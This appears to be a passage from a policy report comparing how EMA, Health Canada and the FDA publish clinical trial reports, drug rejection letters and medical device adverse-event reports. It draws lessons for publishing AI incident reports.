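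Later figures suggest that companies became more selective about redactions, at least for COVID-19 products. *Transparency on Clinical Data* (Quigley, 2023), a presentation by an EMA official, reported that companies proposed commercial redactions in only 7 of the 46 applications published in 2022, and that the agency accepted some of these redactions in three of the seven. COVID-19 treatments and vaccines attracted unusual public attention, so companies may have been more willing to disclose than with an ordinary drug. But by 2023 the agency did not expect to see any commercially confidential information in trial documents.

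### Privacy removed more than commercial secrecy

The 0.01% covers only commercial redactions. Companies must also protect patients' identities, and this affected the published reports far more. In the first year, companies blacked out every patient narrative in 27 of the 54 applications and parts of the narratives in another 11. The remaining 16 had no patient identifiers or no narratives. Companies therefore removed all the narratives in about seven in ten of the applications where narratives might identify a patient.

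Companies also treated adverse events differently. In 11 applications they blacked these out throughout the trial reports, while in 10 they left them all in. Some of the variation was reasonable, because patients with rare diseases are easier to recognise. Companies removed the patient narratives completely in seven of the nine applications for rare-disease drugs. But the amount a reader could learn about a drug's harms could vary greatly with the company's method.

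Companies had more freedom to remove a narrative on privacy grounds than to black out a single phrase on commercial grounds, because the EMA has less control over privacy redactions. It checks whether a company has followed its guidance and may ask for changes, but it does not formally approve the company's method of protecting privacy. The EMA has not reported that companies used privacy to hide embarrassing information.

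The EMA recommends estimating the risk that someone could identify a patient. The calculation starts with the details that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and country:

risk of identification = 1 ÷ number of participants who share those details

The agency suggests a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, which means that about eleven participants should look alike in the data. If too few do, the company can make the details less specific, for example by replacing an age of 56 with "50 to 60" or a country with a continent. It can also shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which hides when events happened but keeps the time between them.

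With these methods, an AI incident report could still explain the failure. If the ventilator patient in the invented case is the only person who fits the description, the risk of identification is 1, which means certainty. If the regulator wrote "medical equipment" instead of "ventilator" and left out the region and month, many more people would fit, and readers could still learn how the agent came to send the order.

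The EMA has since become stricter about narratives. In its 2025 guidance, it tells companies not to remove them completely by default and to explain any exception. Companies also calculate the risk numerically more often. According to the EMA, they did so for only 4 applications in the first year but for 31 of 92 in 2025, when they used a mixture of numbers and judgement for another 17. The figures do not show how many narratives remained readable as a result.

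Anonymisation can also fail through simple mistakes. In 2017 the EMA published a file with see-through black redaction boxes because the company had not locked them. A member of the public noticed the next day, and the agency took the file down within hours. The EMA judged the risk to patients to be negligible, and nobody reported identifying a patient in any of the documents published that year.

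### Who can read and download the reports

Anyone can read the published reports on screen after logging in with an EMA account. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, users can instead choose full access, which lets them download and print the documents. The agency introduced downloading for academic and other non-commercial research. All users must agree not to try to identify patients.

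This is a mild form of tiered access, because both groups see the same text and differ only in what they can do with it. The distinction would matter less for an AI incident report of two or three pages than for a long trial report. Prescrire, an independent French publisher of drug information, objected in *Advancing healthcare policy* in 2014 that the terms of use forced readers into legal agreements.

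More than 3,600 people used the website in its first year and downloaded documents over 80,000 times. In an EMA survey of users, 62% of the 131 respondents worked for or advised the drug industry, and 14% were academic or scientific researchers. Industry respondents mentioned using the site to check how other companies redacted their reports and to keep up with competitors. The survey was voluntary and small, so these percentages may not represent all users.

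Requests for unpublished documents show a similar pattern. In 2025 drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests the EMA received, and consultants made another 86. Academic and research institutes made 137 and the media 11. Companies are therefore right to expect their rivals to read what the agency releases, but these figures do not show whether they lose money as a result. The EMA's first-year report contains no estimate of commercial harm, and companies also benefit from reading their competitors' documents.

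### Complaints from both sides

When the EMA issued its redaction guidance in 2016, BioPharma Dive reported that drug companies had argued releasing all trial data would endanger their trade secrets, while researchers wanted more complete information to check the results. Some supporters of openness thought the guidance did not go far enough.

The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the industry's main lobby group in Europe, welcomed the guidance and said it clarified what the agency expected, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EFPIA welcomes EMA guidelines* (2016). But companies wanted more notice before they had to submit redacted reports, according to Citeline's *Give Us More On Warning On Publishing Our Clinical Data*.

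EFPIA was more critical in 2024, when regulators proposed new guidance on confidential information in drug applications. It argued that releasing a document to one person carries similar risks to publishing it, because the agency has little control over what the recipient does next (EFPIA, 2024). This is a fair objection to any system that relies on readers keeping a promise. It applies equally to a regulator that gives AI incident logs to vetted researchers, unless the researchers have to work on the regulator's own computers.

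The group also considers all manufacturing information, including analytical methods and a drug's formulation, commercially confidential. It asked the EMA to exclude whole sections of drug applications from release. The EMA had already accepted some redactions of this kind, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a company should have to justify each one. The first-year figures support the EMA's approach, because the agency found that many of the individual claims it examined concerned information that was already public.

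Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, made the opposite complaint. The group's *EMA's Final Policy on Access to Clinical Data* warned that the 2014 policy gave companies "the upper hand" by letting them redact information on commercial grounds. The agency later rejected three-quarters of the redactions companies proposed on those grounds, which suggests that this fear was exaggerated. But the critics had a stronger point about privacy, because companies still chose how to protect it and many removed the narratives altogether.

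### The court rulings of January 2020

The question that AbbVie and InterMune had left open came back to court in two other cases. PTC Therapeutics wanted to stop the EMA from releasing a trial report on Translarna, a drug for a rare muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies lost in the General Court in 2018 and appealed to the Court of Justice.

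The companies argued for a general presumption that such reports are confidential, which would let the EMA refuse access to them without examining each one. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the court on both cases, thought that the presumption should apply. The court disagreed and dismissed the appeals on 22 January 2020 in *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (C-175/18 P) and *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA* (C-178/18 P).

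The court held that an institution may sometimes rely on a general presumption of confidentiality but does not have to. The EMA was entitled to examine the documents and release whatever was not confidential. If it refuses access, it must normally explain how release could "specifically and actually undermine" the interest it wants to protect. The risk must be "reasonably foreseeable" and not "purely hypothetical".

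A company that opposes release must identify the sensitive passages and explain the harm of publishing them before the agency decides. PTC had argued that its whole report was confidential, and the court found this too general. The EMA had already blacked out some details, including references to PTC's discussions with the FDA, so the dispute was over releasing a partly redacted report.

The rulings concerned documents requested under Regulation 1049/2001. They did not order the EMA to publish trial reports routinely, and the agency could still change Policy 0070. But the EMA tries to treat redactions the same way under the regulation and the policy, and the court's test is close to what the agency already required in the justification table. A company that writes only "confidential business information" next to a paragraph would meet neither standard.

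For AI incident reports, the test would separate real security or commercial problems from general unease. A developer could meet it by saying that a particular sentence in the failure narrative would help attackers repeat an exploit that has not been fixed, because that harm is specific and foreseeable. Saying that competitors might learn something from the report would not be enough unless the developer explained what they would learn and how it would hurt the company.

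### Suspension, relaunch and backlog

The EMA struggled to find enough staff for Policy 0070 from the start. It had planned to publish each file within 60 days of the final decision on a drug, but it lacked the resources to do so in the first year. The agency then had to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and in December 2018 it suspended publication. In March 2019 it adopted a revised version of the policy, *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data* (2019), although it was still not publishing new files.

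The EMA resumed publication in 2020 for COVID-19 products only. In September 2023 it added applications for new active substances, meaning drugs whose main ingredient it had not approved before. Since May 2025 it has also covered major new uses and new forms of approved drugs, and all new applications except those for generics and similar copies of existing drugs. The exclusion is significant because generics and similar copies made up 15 of the 54 applications published in the first year. The agency's current deadline for publication is 120 days after its scientific committee gives an opinion, according to *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024).

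*Legacy procedures* (Fernández López, 2024), another presentation by EMA staff, puts the backlog from the years of suspension at more than 1,800 applications. The agency published files from 92 applications in 2025. At that rate, it would need almost 20 years to clear the backlog, even if it published no files from new applications. The presentation includes a proposal to publish an older file only when someone asks for it.

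Releasing reports on request would direct the agency's effort towards documents that people want to read, but its request system is also slow. At the end of 2025, the EMA had 421 queued requests that it had not started processing. It refused only 14 requests outright that year. A researcher was therefore much more likely to wait than to be formally refused, and the agency does not have to prove any harm to delay a request.

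An AI incident report might have fewer than ten pages, plus logs, while the first-year drug files averaged about 24,000 pages per application. An AI regulator could therefore review redactions in the report in hours instead of months. An 84-day procedure would still be far too slow for a warning to other users, so the regulator would need to publish the warning first and settle disputes over the rest of the narrative afterwards.

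## Health Canada's rule and the FDA's rejection letters

The EMA publishes trial reports under a policy that it can change and has suspended for years. Canada wrote an equivalent requirement into law. The United States first asked companies to volunteer their reports, but only one agreed. The FDA eventually began publishing its own letters explaining why it rejected drugs.

### The researcher who would not sign

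In 2014 Canada's Parliament passed the Protecting Canadians from Unsafe Drugs Act, known as Vanessa's Law. It lets Health Canada, the national drug regulator, give a company's confidential business information to someone whose work protects or promotes public health, if the disclosure serves that purpose. In early 2016 Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, used the law to ask for data on three human papillomavirus vaccines and two influenza drugs.

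Health Canada agreed, after months of correspondence, that Doshi met both conditions. But it wanted a signed confidentiality agreement, and when Doshi refused, it denied the requests. Doshi and a colleague took the regulator to court with free help from a law firm, as they recount in The BMJ's *Precedent pushing practice* (2018). Roche had wanted a similar agreement from the Tamiflu reviewers in 2009. A reviewer who signs one can read a trial report but may be unable to tell anyone that the journal article about it is wrong.

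In July 2018 the Federal Court ruled for Doshi. The court found it unreasonable for Health Canada to justify its refusal with a blanket policy of keeping trial results confidential, according to Fasken's *Federal Court finds that Health Canada cannot withhold clinical Trial Data* (2018). The ruling covered only Doshi's requests, so anyone else would still have had to persuade Health Canada that they qualified. By then the government had already drafted regulations that would make most such requests unnecessary.

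### Secrecy that ends when the regulator decides

Canada registered the *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (Canada Gazette, 2019) on 4 March 2019, together with similar rules for medical devices. The clinical information in a drug application can remain confidential while Health Canada is assessing the drug. Once Health Canada makes its final decision, most of that information stops being confidential business information, and the company can no longer object to its release on commercial grounds.

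Pharma in Brief's *Health Canada publishes new amendments to the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) lists two decisions besides approval that end secrecy, both for applications that Health Canada treats as withdrawn after finding them deficient or non-compliant. In both cases, secrecy lasts until the company has run out of time to send more information and has finished any request for reconsideration. A company therefore can't keep an unfavourable trial secret by letting its application lapse. This matters because failed applications may contain the results that a company has least reason to publish.

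The regulations make two exceptions. A company can still keep confidential any information that it did not use to support the drug's proposed use, such as early results for a different disease. It can also keep confidential its descriptions of tests and methods that only it uses. The EMA accepts similar redactions for future development plans and laboratory methods.

Health Canada does not release individual patient records either, according to Torys' *Public access to clinical information on drugs and medical devices granted* (2019). The published files would therefore not be enough to repeat the Study 329 team's check of harms.

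Companies prepare the redacted versions. Bereskin & Parr's *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher* explains that the draft rules the government proposed in 2017 allowed Health Canada to disclose information that was no longer confidential without notifying the company or getting its consent. Torys warned manufacturers that the regulator might release a report without their input if they missed the deadlines for redacting it. For decisions made before March 2019, readers have to request the files through an online portal.

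The main difference from the European system is that the EMA asks a company to predict how releasing a particular passage would harm it, while Health Canada mostly has to ask whether the passage falls within one of two categories. Health Canada can settle that by checking facts, such as whether the company relied on the trial or whether anyone else uses the laboratory test. The drawback is that a company with a real commercial secret outside both categories has no grounds for keeping it confidential, however serious the harm.

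A law on AI incident reports could borrow the expiry date for confidentiality, but it would need a different trigger, because nobody approves or rejects an incident. Confidentiality could end when the developer repairs the fault or when the regulator closes its investigation. Either could take years, so the law would also need a fixed limit. In the invented electricity case, the unconfirmed suspicion about the system prompt might stay confidential until the regulator closed its investigation or a year had passed, whichever came first.

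### The pilot that one company joined

In January 2018 the FDA announced a pilot in which it would publish parts of the clinical study reports for up to nine recently approved drugs, if their makers volunteered. For each pivotal trial (one central to the approval), it would post the body of the report, the protocol with its amendments, and the statistical analysis plan. In answer to companies' questions, the FDA (2018) said it would not post complete listings of patient data or full narratives of adverse events. Even with nine volunteers, the pilot would have left out those full narratives, which are the part of a trial report closest to a failure narrative.

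Janssen was the only company to take part, with a report on its prostate cancer drug Erleada. Cochrane's *An Open Letter in Response to the FDA's Public Comment Request* judged that this report contained substantially more information than a journal article would have. By June 2019 the FDA was already turning away from the pilot because so few companies were interested, and it formally ended it on 26 March 2020 (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Ends CSR Pilot, Plots New Approach for Disclosing Study Reports*). The agency said it was working on another way to disclose study reports.

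Few companies volunteered, probably more because of the incentives than because of any particular secret. A company that volunteered would let competitors read its report without seeing theirs, and would invite outsiders to look for mistakes. The EMA was publishing similar documents at the time, so the contents could be released. In a statement reproduced in Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA continues to support transparency and collaboration in drug approval process*, the FDA noted that regulators in different countries work under different laws and transparency standards.

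### What companies leave out when the FDA says no

When the FDA decides that it can't approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often recommends ways to correct them. The letter is the closest thing in drug regulation to an official account of a failure, because the regulator writes it after studying the full application. However, it explains why the application failed, not how a particular person was harmed.

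For years the FDA published these letters only if it later approved the drug. Until then, the public learned about a rejection only if the company disclosed it. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and other FDA staff had access to the letters, and in 2015 they published a comparison with the companies' press releases in The BMJ. They divided each of 61 letters into separate statements about what was wrong and looked for matching statements in the press release. RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency* and AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?* (2015) report the results.

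| What the FDA told the company | In the letters | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for not approving the drug | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons concerning efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among patients who took the drug | 7 | 1 |

The 14% figure exaggerates how much companies concealed. The average letter contained about 11 reasons, some minor, and no press release would list them all. Companies were much more open about the need for a new trial, which costs money and delays the product, so investors were likely to find out anyway.

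Omitting the deaths is harder to excuse, because a company is unlikely to leave out more deaths among treated patients just to save space, though seven letters are too few for a reliable percentage. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) also reports that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters and, for another 21%, issued releases that matched none of the FDA's statements. So for about two in five rejections, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from company announcements.

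Outsiders could not check the team's matching because the letters were still confidential, but the pattern fits what happened with Study 329. If an AI regulator sent its findings only to the developer, the public would likewise have to rely on the developer's version.

### The FDA starts publishing the letters

An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency disclose its rejection letters when it issued them. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, later said it had left the letters unpublished because redacting them would have required too many staff. Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts this history in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

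In July 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024 and called this "radical transparency". The phrase overstated the change, because the new database mainly made the letters easier to find. Every letter concerned a product that the agency had since approved, and most were already available in the approval files, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*.

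The larger change came in September 2025, when the FDA released 89 letters about products it had not approved and promised to publish future letters promptly. It said it would redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but not company names, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. A year later, *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs, counted 458 released letters.

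Some of these letters contradicted or added to what companies had told the public. PharmaVoice reports that the FDA's letter on a Corcept Therapeutics drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, differed from what the company told investors. Ascelia Pharma, which makes a contrast agent for liver scans, at first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation.

Days after the FDA posted its letter to Ascelia, the company gave a fuller explanation. The agency had objected to a second reading of the trial's images, which the company arranged after the first readers did not find the product superior. The FDA thought knowledge of the earlier results might have biased the new readers' training. Ascelia replied that the new readers were independent and had not seen those results, and that it had discussed the approach with the agency beforehand. Publication let readers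 see what the disagreement was about, though it did not settle who was right.

One analyst called investors' reaction to the change "unanimously positive" and expected the change to improve communication by small companies with inexperienced managers (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). Florence, Fox and colleagues (2025) warned their law firm's clients in *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters* that the change also exposes companies to greater legal risk if a press release leaves out something important.

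### The case against publication

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The company wanted the agency to warn applicants before publishing a rejection letter and give them 10 days to contest the release, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. It also argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs was illegal and should stop.

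The legal argument rests largely on the FDA's own regulations, which generally prevent the agency from revealing that an application exists before it approves the drug, unless the application is already public knowledge. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that the petitioner's lawyers searched the FDA's database and found that, of 127 letters about unapproved applications, at least 36 concerned applications that nobody had previously disclosed or acknowledged. Under the rules, even the existence of those letters was confidential, so redacting their contents would not have solved the problem.

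The petitioner also complained about the redactions. The FDA decided alone what to black out, and in four letters it allegedly left in detailed clinical criticisms that would help competitors. The company also accused the agency of changing a long-standing position without properly explaining the change or considering companies that had relied on it. Dickos and Butler, both lawyers, thought these points deserved an answer. But they doubted the claim that consulting with companies would reduce the agency's workload, since its staff would still have to propose redactions and then discuss them.

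The petition's policy argument, that competitors could use the letters to avoid mistakes another company had paid to discover, is weaker. This may be a real commercial loss, but the FDA considers it a benefit because other companies would waste less time on trials that can't support approval. The benefit would be even greater with AI incidents. Incident reporting is meant to let another electricity supplier, for example, learn from its rival's experience to block unapproved disconnection orders.

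### Paused, resumed and paused again

The FDA stopped releasing letters in April 2026, after the petition, but did not confirm the pause until July. Makary, the policy's main supporter, had left in May. Days after confirming the pause, the agency published 14 more letters and said that publication would continue. It told Fierce Biotech that it had used the pause to improve how it reviewed and redacted the letters (*FDA plans release more drug rejection letters controversial policy resumes*).

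The new batch was less informative. Only three of the 14 letters raised clinical problems, and PharmaVoice found some so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. The letter to Galderma about a competitor to Botox revealed little more than that inspectors had found deficiencies at a factory. Company announcements are usually less specific than the FDA's letters, but Galderma's was more specific. The FDA may still have been right to protect manufacturing details.

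The agency also planned to change the regulations at the centre of the dispute. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency's July agenda included a proposed rule, targeted for October 2026, under which it would no longer presume that the existence of an application is confidential. Eglovitch notes that US agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. In October the FDA was still defending the policy, citing Lurie's 14% figure as evidence that selective disclosure can mislead patients and investors.

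On 12 November the trade press reported another apparent pause (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Yet by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters it sent later in November, one to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug and one to Capricor Therapeutics about a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) sensibly advised companies to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon see the letter, but a company receiving a letter in late 2026 could not be sure whether or when the FDA would publish it.

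### A legal deadline, volunteers or an agency's choice

| | Health Canada's rule | FDA pilot | FDA rejection letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Regulation | Company's consent | Agency's decision |
| What becomes public | Most clinical information in an application | Parts of trial reports on approved drugs | The regulator's reasons for refusing approval |
| When | After the final decision | After approval | Soon after the letter, when the policy is active |
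| Company's role in redaction | Prepares the redacted version by a deadline | Agrees to the release | None before publication |
| Who can stop publication | The government, by changing the regulation | Any company, by not volunteering | The agency, at any time |

The voluntary route worked worst because companies with something to hide could decline. Leaving disclosure to the agency's discretion produced far more documents, and quickly. The FDA released its first letters on unapproved drugs without consulting the public, while Canada took about 15 months to turn a draft regulation into a final one. But the FDA's speed also made its policy easy to challenge, and the policy's future depended heavily on who led the agency.

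Canada's approach gives both companies and readers more certainty. A company there knows before applying which information will become public and which can remain secret. American companies had applied under a rule that promised confidentiality, so they had some reason to feel that the FDA had changed the terms afterwards.

An AI incident law could avoid that complaint by setting the terms before the first report arrives. It would have to specify whether the existence of a report is confidential, because a list of redactable fields does not settle that. If it is, a regulator could not publish how many incidents each developer had reported, and customers of the model in the invented case would not know there was an incident to ask about.

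## Public malfunction reports for medical devices, including AI devices

Clinical study reports and rejection letters are easier to publish fairly than AI incident reports. A company plans a trial, completes it, and writes it up so that a regulator can decide about one drug. Someone reporting an incident may have had only a few days to investigate. They may not know the cause, may have heard only one side, and may be describing harm unrelated to the product. A publication rule that works for finished trials could spread false accusations if a regulator applied it to incident reports.

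This objection is sound, and it makes adverse-event reports the closer comparison. These reports describe suspected harm from products already in use. They also arrive early and incomplete, and often only allege a cause. The FDA has published such reports on medical devices since 1999 in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The database covers devices that use AI and includes the free-text narratives as well as the tick-box fields.

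### What MAUDE publishes

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report to the FDA, while doctors and patients may choose to. A manufacturer has to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would likely kill or seriously injure someone, so MAUDE covers near misses. The usual deadline is 30 days. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million reports a year. The same page lists the published fields, which correspond roughly to the three disputed details of an AI incident report.

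| AI incident report | Closest fields in MAUDE | What the public does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Brand, model, catalogue and lot numbers; unique device identifier | A separate field for the software version |
| Deployment context | Type of place, such as an operating room or the patient's home; who operated the device | The name of the hospital or other facility |
| Failure narrative | Description of the event, the manufacturer's comments, problem codes | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information, personal details |

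The FDA redacts reports itself before releasing them. The law requires it to remove trade secrets, confidential commercial or financial information, and anything that would clearly invade someone's privacy, including the identity of the person who reported the event. LegalFix's *What information from the reports do we disclose to the public?* shows that the privacy rule also covers the serial numbers of implants. With two million reports a year, the agency could not negotiate each passage with the manufacturer as the EMA does.

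Hiding the facility's identity but publishing its type is a useful compromise. In the invented electricity case, readers would learn that a billing agent could send disconnection orders without a clerk's approval, but not which supplier had set it up that way. Other suppliers could then check their own systems, but the affected households could not use the report to hold their supplier to account.

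The FDA warns that the reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that a report does not prove the device caused the event. It also warns against using them to calculate how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and MAUDE does not record how often devices are used. Similarly, crash reports for automated vehicles can't be used to calculate a crash rate without mileage data. The number of reports can also rise after news coverage, even if the device has not become more dangerous.

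Many reports are also late. Nearly 30% of the reports in *The BMJ*'s study, which covered September 2019 to December 2022, missed the deadline or lacked a valid date (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). More than 400,000 arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event (BMJ Group, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*).

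### Millions of reports outside the public database

In the early years of device reporting, about 15 FDA employees reviewed thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, a former official, called the work "mind-numbing". The agency began to let manufacturers apply for an exemption that allowed them to report well-known problems with particular devices in a spreadsheet every few months instead of individually. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting and says it began in 1997.

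The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE because, the FDA said, their format was incompatible with the database. Manufacturers therefore did not have to show that the contents were commercially sensitive. Kessler recalled that the agency at first published a list of the exempted devices, but it later stopped.

One of them was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue. After a stapler locked up during an operation to remove an appendix, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar cases and found "nothing". He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

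Journalists at Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, found passing references in public records to the exemptions and questioned the FDA for months. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, which they published in March 2019, revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public system since 2016. In 2016 alone, the non-public system received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while MAUDE received 84.

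Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, had never heard of the programme, and neither had the device experts at ECRI, a non-profit that advises hospitals on safety. Scott Gottlieb, then the commissioner, said in KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA* that he had not known the full scale of the reports missing from MAUDE. He had no immediate plans to release them.

Three months after the investigation, the FDA ended the programme and released 5.7 million records. A data firm calculated that these made up about 40% of all device reports over the previous two decades, according to KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*. Anyone who had relied on MAUDE had been missing these reports, usually without knowing it. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted the incidents by device.

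| Device | Incidents in the released records |
|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 |

The FDA replied that the figure for glucose meters was no surprise, because about a tenth of Americans have diabetes and most of them use a meter several times a day. That is a reasonable explanation for the largest number in the table, but not for the deaths. The records included 176 deaths, although the programme's rules excluded all deaths except some involving certain heart valves. KFF Health News found that 59 did not qualify for the exception, and that manufacturers appeared to have revised only eight of those reports in later filings. At least one death may not have been caused by the device, since Medtronic attributed a death reported with its insulin pump to a stroke and pneumonia.

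The clinicians quoted in these articles objected to the secrecy, but none described an operation they would have done differently. S. Lori Brown, a former FDA official who had studied the stapler data, said doctors who relied on the public reports could easily misjudge a device's safety. Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor, sued the stapler maker Covidien over a leak after her colon surgery. She thought publishing the reports might have pushed the company to design a safer stapler. Covidien denied her claims.

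The evidence is better on what hospitals could do once they had the figures. ECRI named misuse of surgical staplers its top technology hazard, noted that most of the reports had not previously been public, and advised surgeons to have a backup plan in case a stapler failed. The FDA later moved staplers into a category with stricter oversight. It had begun reviewing them soon after the investigation appeared, so publicity probably mattered as much as the records.

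Summary reporting continued after 2019. Makers of more than 5,600 types of device could still combine similar malfunctions in one public report, which states how many events it represents. The FDA also kept granting exemptions that it never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), which describes a study in *The BMJ*. Of the summary reports in the study, 57% identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

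An AI regulator could face the same pressure to combine reports if one faulty release caused thousands of similar incidents. Summaries would be reasonable if the regulator published who could file them and checked the number of events in each.

### Reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on AI devices. It links 823 FDA-cleared devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of these reports. The study then examines four fields that help readers interpret a report.

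| Missing information | AI devices | Comparison figure for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The FDA has dozens of codes for where an event occurred, but none of the 943 reports included a usable location. Location matters more for AI than for a scalpel because a model that works well in one hospital may perform poorly with different patients in another. Adding a field for deployment context to a form will achieve little if the regulator accepts reports that leave it blank. Some manufacturers tried to get the missing information, but users refused to help or did not reply.

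Babic and colleagues did not measure how often the software version was missing. MAUDE has no separate field for it, so a reader can learn it only if the narrative or one of the identification numbers indicates it.

The narratives corrected some of the coded entries. Manufacturers had classified two events as deaths, but both narratives indicated that the device was not responsible. In another case, a patient whose heart scan had been analysed as normal later needed urgent treatment. The event was coded as "injury", which might suggest that the software had failed, but the company investigated and blamed a human analyst. Publishing the codes without the narratives would have been less fair to these companies.

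The number of reports was also a poor measure of how dangerous a device was. Users of the glucose monitor sent many complaints about problems they had caused themselves, such as by using expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Some AI failures cannot be detected from a report about one patient. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, since about 80 should have been ill. But no single patient's result proves this, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on how their devices perform across groups of patients and on changes in where they are used. An AI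 incident law would need similar reports to detect errors that are visible only in totals.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Only 52 of the devices had any reports in MAUDE, and manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903. The team also collected safety notices from European regulators' websites and coded the problems in both the reports and the notices. For 18 devices, they coded at least one report or notice as "insufficient information". Manufacturers had recalled nine of those 18 devices.

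After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that this code was associated with about three times the risk of recall at any given time. Because there were so few recalls, the true figure could range from a slightly lower risk to almost 13 times the risk. Even so, a vague report should not reassure anyone and may be a reason to ask the manufacturer more questions.

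### How people have used the raw reports

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, shows both the value of public reports and the risk of misreading them. Reporters found at least 1,401 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The investigation focused on TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI to it, and at least 100 afterwards.

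Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often in the later period, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event, so the increase may be less alarming than it looks. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. The company that now owns TruDi said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Reuters used the data fairly, because it told readers that the role of AI was unclear. A field for the software version would have helped both sides, because it could show which of the later reports involved the new software.

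Death counts are just as easy to misread. KFF Health News found more than 4,500 reports since August 2017 in which a heart pump called HeartMate 3 may have caused or contributed to a death. People who receive such pumps are already seriously ill, so the total alone does not show that the pump is unsafe. But in nearly 90% of the reports, the manufacturer said it had found no problem with the device or its use. The public could see how often the company found no fault with its own product only because the FDA published the company's findings as well as the count.

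In March 2026 the FDA launched a new system that publishes reports in real time, and planned to move MAUDE's records into it by the end of May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), written by the law firm Morgan Lewis for drug and device companies, warns that easier searching may lead outsiders to take data out of context and may encourage lawsuits. The prediction is reasonable, but the firm gives no example of a company that lost sales or a trade secret because of a published report.

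The 2019 release also led to lawsuits, including class actions against the breast implant maker Allergan. The plaintiffs mainly accused the company of having kept injury reports from the public, so the lawsuits are weak evidence that publication itself did harm. The device industry's main trade group, AdvaMed, supported the release, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Releases Millions of Records of Incidents Involving Medical Devices*. AdvaMed would have had little reason to support it if it expected the records to expose its members' secrets.

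Christine Posin, a former manager at a device company, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors a printout of the public reports and leave out everything filed elsewhere. Medtronic, which owns Covidien, used the exemption for staplers until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it never had. A surgeon comparing the two companies in MAUDE could have thought one company's staplers were safer when the companies had only filed their reports in different places.

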